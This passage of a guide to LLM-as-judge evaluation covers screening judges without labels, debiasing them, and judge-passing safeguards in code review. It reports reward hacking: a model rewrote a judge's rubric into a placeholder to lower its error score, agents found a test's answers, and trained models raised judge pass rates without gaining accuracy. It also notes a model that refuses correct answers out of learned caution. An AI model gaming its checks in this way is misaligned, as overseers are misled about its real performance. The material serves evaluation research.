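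Skipping the correction can be worse than paying for the labels. Suppose several author models answer yes-or-no questions, and each one correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer counts as a disagreement with the judge, so the best model disagrees most often and ranks last.

All of this assumes the human labels are correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that combining a few expert labels with many model labels gave better results on average than using the expert labels alone, but it also assumed the experts were right. If the experts make the same mistake as the judge, no correction of this kind will detect it.

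### Screening judges without labels

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested how much of the screening a team can do before an expert has graded anything. Five judges rated 1,200 replies on seven qualities, including correctness and safety. The replies came from small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were large hosted models, and the other three could run on the institution's own computers.

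After choosing the qualities to measure, DeShong and colleagues:

1. looked for missing, invalid or constant scores
2. checked whether each local judge agreed with the hosted judges about as well as those two agreed with each other
3. looked for judges that favoured their own model family
4. checked whether the choice between two coaching models depended on the judge.

A last stage, in which experts grade replies without seeing the judges' scores, has not happened yet.

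The screening included 35 replies in which a coaching model ran on until it hit the length limit, nearly always with repeated, unrelated or made-up text. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges rated these replies 0.37 to 0.55 points lower for relevance than complete ones. The fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, rated both kinds almost the same (0.98 against 0.99). On six of the seven qualities, it also agreed with the hosted judges less than they agreed with each other, and it did not advance past the screening.

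GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 39 replies where none of the other four judges did. Only an expert can determine whether these were real errors that the others missed or false alarms.

A local judge also passed the comparison unless the data showed that it agreed less well than the hosted judges did. With fewer replies, the intervals would be wider and a poor judge could pass more easily. Because the standard was similarity to two other models, the screening would keep a judge that shared their errors and might drop one that was right when they were wrong.

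This kind of screening can therefore reject a judge whose output is unusable or that barely reacts to broken work, but it can't show that a judge is accurate, as DeShong and colleagues acknowledge. A team with ten candidates and little time can use it to decide quickly which three to test on labelled fixtures.

Removing a judge's suspected biases without human labels is risky too, because the judge may be favoring something that people also prefer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined summaries that people had rated. Longer summaries received better ratings, with a correlation of 0.79, so correcting the judge for its preference for length made it worse at picking out the best ones.

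### When the author model learns to satisfy the judge

Some teams use a judge's score to train the author model, which turns the judge into a *training target*. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Averaging over many examples removes most of the noise in a judge's scores, but not the bias. The author model can therefore raise its score either by improving its work or by moving towards whatever the judge overrates. *Reward hacking* is when the score rises through the bias while the true quality stays the same or falls.

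Even a rare error can spread to most of a model's diffs if the model is repeatedly trained on the diffs a judge passes. Suppose 70% of an author model's diffs are correct, 29% have a visible bug, and 1% have a kind of bug that the judge never detects. The judge passes 95% of the correct diffs, 10% of those with a visible bug, and all of those with a hidden one. In each round, the team keeps only the diffs that pass and trains the model to produce the same mix.

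| Rounds of training | Correct | Visible bug | Hidden bug | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 70% |
| 1 | 94% | 4% | 1% | 92% |
| 10 | 98% | 0% | 2% | 95% |
| 50 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 96% |
| 100 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 99% |

For the first ten rounds, training works well. Once the visible bugs are gone, diffs with hidden bugs have a small advantage because the judge still rejects 5% of the correct diffs. The pass rate keeps rising while the code gets worse. In this example, the decline is caused by those wrong rejections, since hidden bugs would level off at about 1.4% if the judge never rejected correct code.

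In real training, a model can also find new kinds of error, but experiments show a similar gap between score and quality. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a study by Zhou (2026) in which Qwen3 models trained on school mathematics with a judge that had no reference answers. The judge passed a growing share of answers while the models' accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted these errors, so a second judge might not have revealed the problem.

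False alarms can also make a model overly cautious, as Trębacz and colleagues feared. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a model that refuses to give a correct answer it could produce because its grader rated answers of that kind as doubtful.

A team that never trains a model can run into the same problem if its coding agent revises a diff until the judge passes it. The final diff may satisfy the judge without working. Wahi warns that retries can converge on what satisfies the grader instead of what completes the task.

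In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to reference scores. The model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped giving usable ratings and the scoring program filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92. In another case, a wrong label led the system to delete correct compliance rules.

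Wahi also reports a contract-review system that scored 100% on a 47-case test because the agents had found the answers; its true rate was about 68%. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, these are single observations, not a controlled comparison. They show that such failures happen, but not how often.

Judged text can also influence a judge improperly, which is another reason not to treat a pass as proof.

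A team that wants to train against a judge should first measure how often it passes the author model's wrong work. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* mentions a preregistered study of code in which an audit before training tracked the wrong programs that training later rewarded. The team can also update the judge as the author model changes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screen, describes a system that trains its reward model on the current agent's own attempts. The survey still lists robustness under sustained training as an open problem.

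### Does a more accurate judge lead to better results?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using judges' scores as the reward. They compared several ways of asking for a judgement and measured both the judges' accuracy and the trained models' results.

In one comparison, the judge either gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 cases. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, it did so in seven of eight, even though ratings made that judge less accurate in all four settings. Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties. Training compares several answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from them when they all get the same score.

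This doesn't mean that accuracy is unimportant. In the other two comparisons, better judgements and better models mostly went together. Asking the judge about all the criteria at once made it less accurate in seven of eight settings and gave the better model in only 6 of 16. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best model in 12 of 16. (Wahi found the opposite order helpful in one round of tuning, so a team should test both.)

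The evidence that accuracy and results conflict is also fairly weak. Many of the differences between trained models are small compared with the variation between runs. Three stronger models supplied the reference labels, and one of them also graded the trained models. The labels were the three models' majority vote for true-or-false verdicts and their average for ratings, so the two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable.

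The same kind of judge can also help in one use and do harm in another. When judges picked the best of several finished answers, results improved in all 32 cases, by an average of 7.8 points with four answers to choose from and 17.2 points with forty. When they scored unfinished answers to decide which to continue, Llama 3.1 8B's results on science questions fell from 55.1 to as low as 40.5. A team should therefore measure the outcome it wants, such as fewer bugs in production, as well as the judge's error rates.

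In code review, the result also depends on how carefully engineers read the diffs that the judge has passed. Suppose engineers find 60% of bugs on their own and a judge finds 50%, independently of each other. Together they find 80%. If the engineers stop reading diffs that the judge has passed, the total falls to 50%, which is worse than having no judge. If they still read those diffs but catch only 20% of the bugs in them, the total is 60%, the same as without a judge.

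OpenAI warns against this kind of over-reliance. It could easily happen, since CodeReviewBench found that people often do nothing more after a bot's review. A team can check for it by putting a few faulty diffs that the judge has passed into the human review queue, with a safeguard so that none can be merged. This takes some of the reviewers' time, and they should be told that the team runs such checks.

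### What each safeguard costs

Executable tests are the best way to resolve doubtful labels, and persuasive comments don't affect their results. They take seconds to run, but someone has to work out the right result for each one. If the author model can see the tests or trains on them, it may also learn to pass them without writing code that works in other cases. It could pass tests for orders of five and twenty items and still handle an order of ten incorrectly, so the team should keep some tests hidden.

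*Human audits* show whether daily work still resembles the fixtures. Checking 100 passes a month takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. Checking 50 takes half as long, but with the new author model from the earlier example, a sample of 50 would contain no bugs about 9% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a sample of 100. A team could check 100 passes a month for the first few months after any change to the author model, the judge or the codebase, then fewer while the results stay steady.

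Limiting what a model's verdict can decide reduces the harm when the other safeguards fail. In Wahi's system, a failed mechanical check always overrides a model's approval. A software team could use the same rule for its tests and also require human approval for changes to payments, security or stored data. If 150 of 1,000 monthly diffs fall into those groups and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewers would spend 50 hours a month on them, and authors would also spend time waiting.

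An easier way to limit the judge is to let it block a merge but never approve one. False alarms still waste time, but a bug the judge misses gets the same human review it would have had without the judge, provided that reviewers don't skim changes because the judge passed them.
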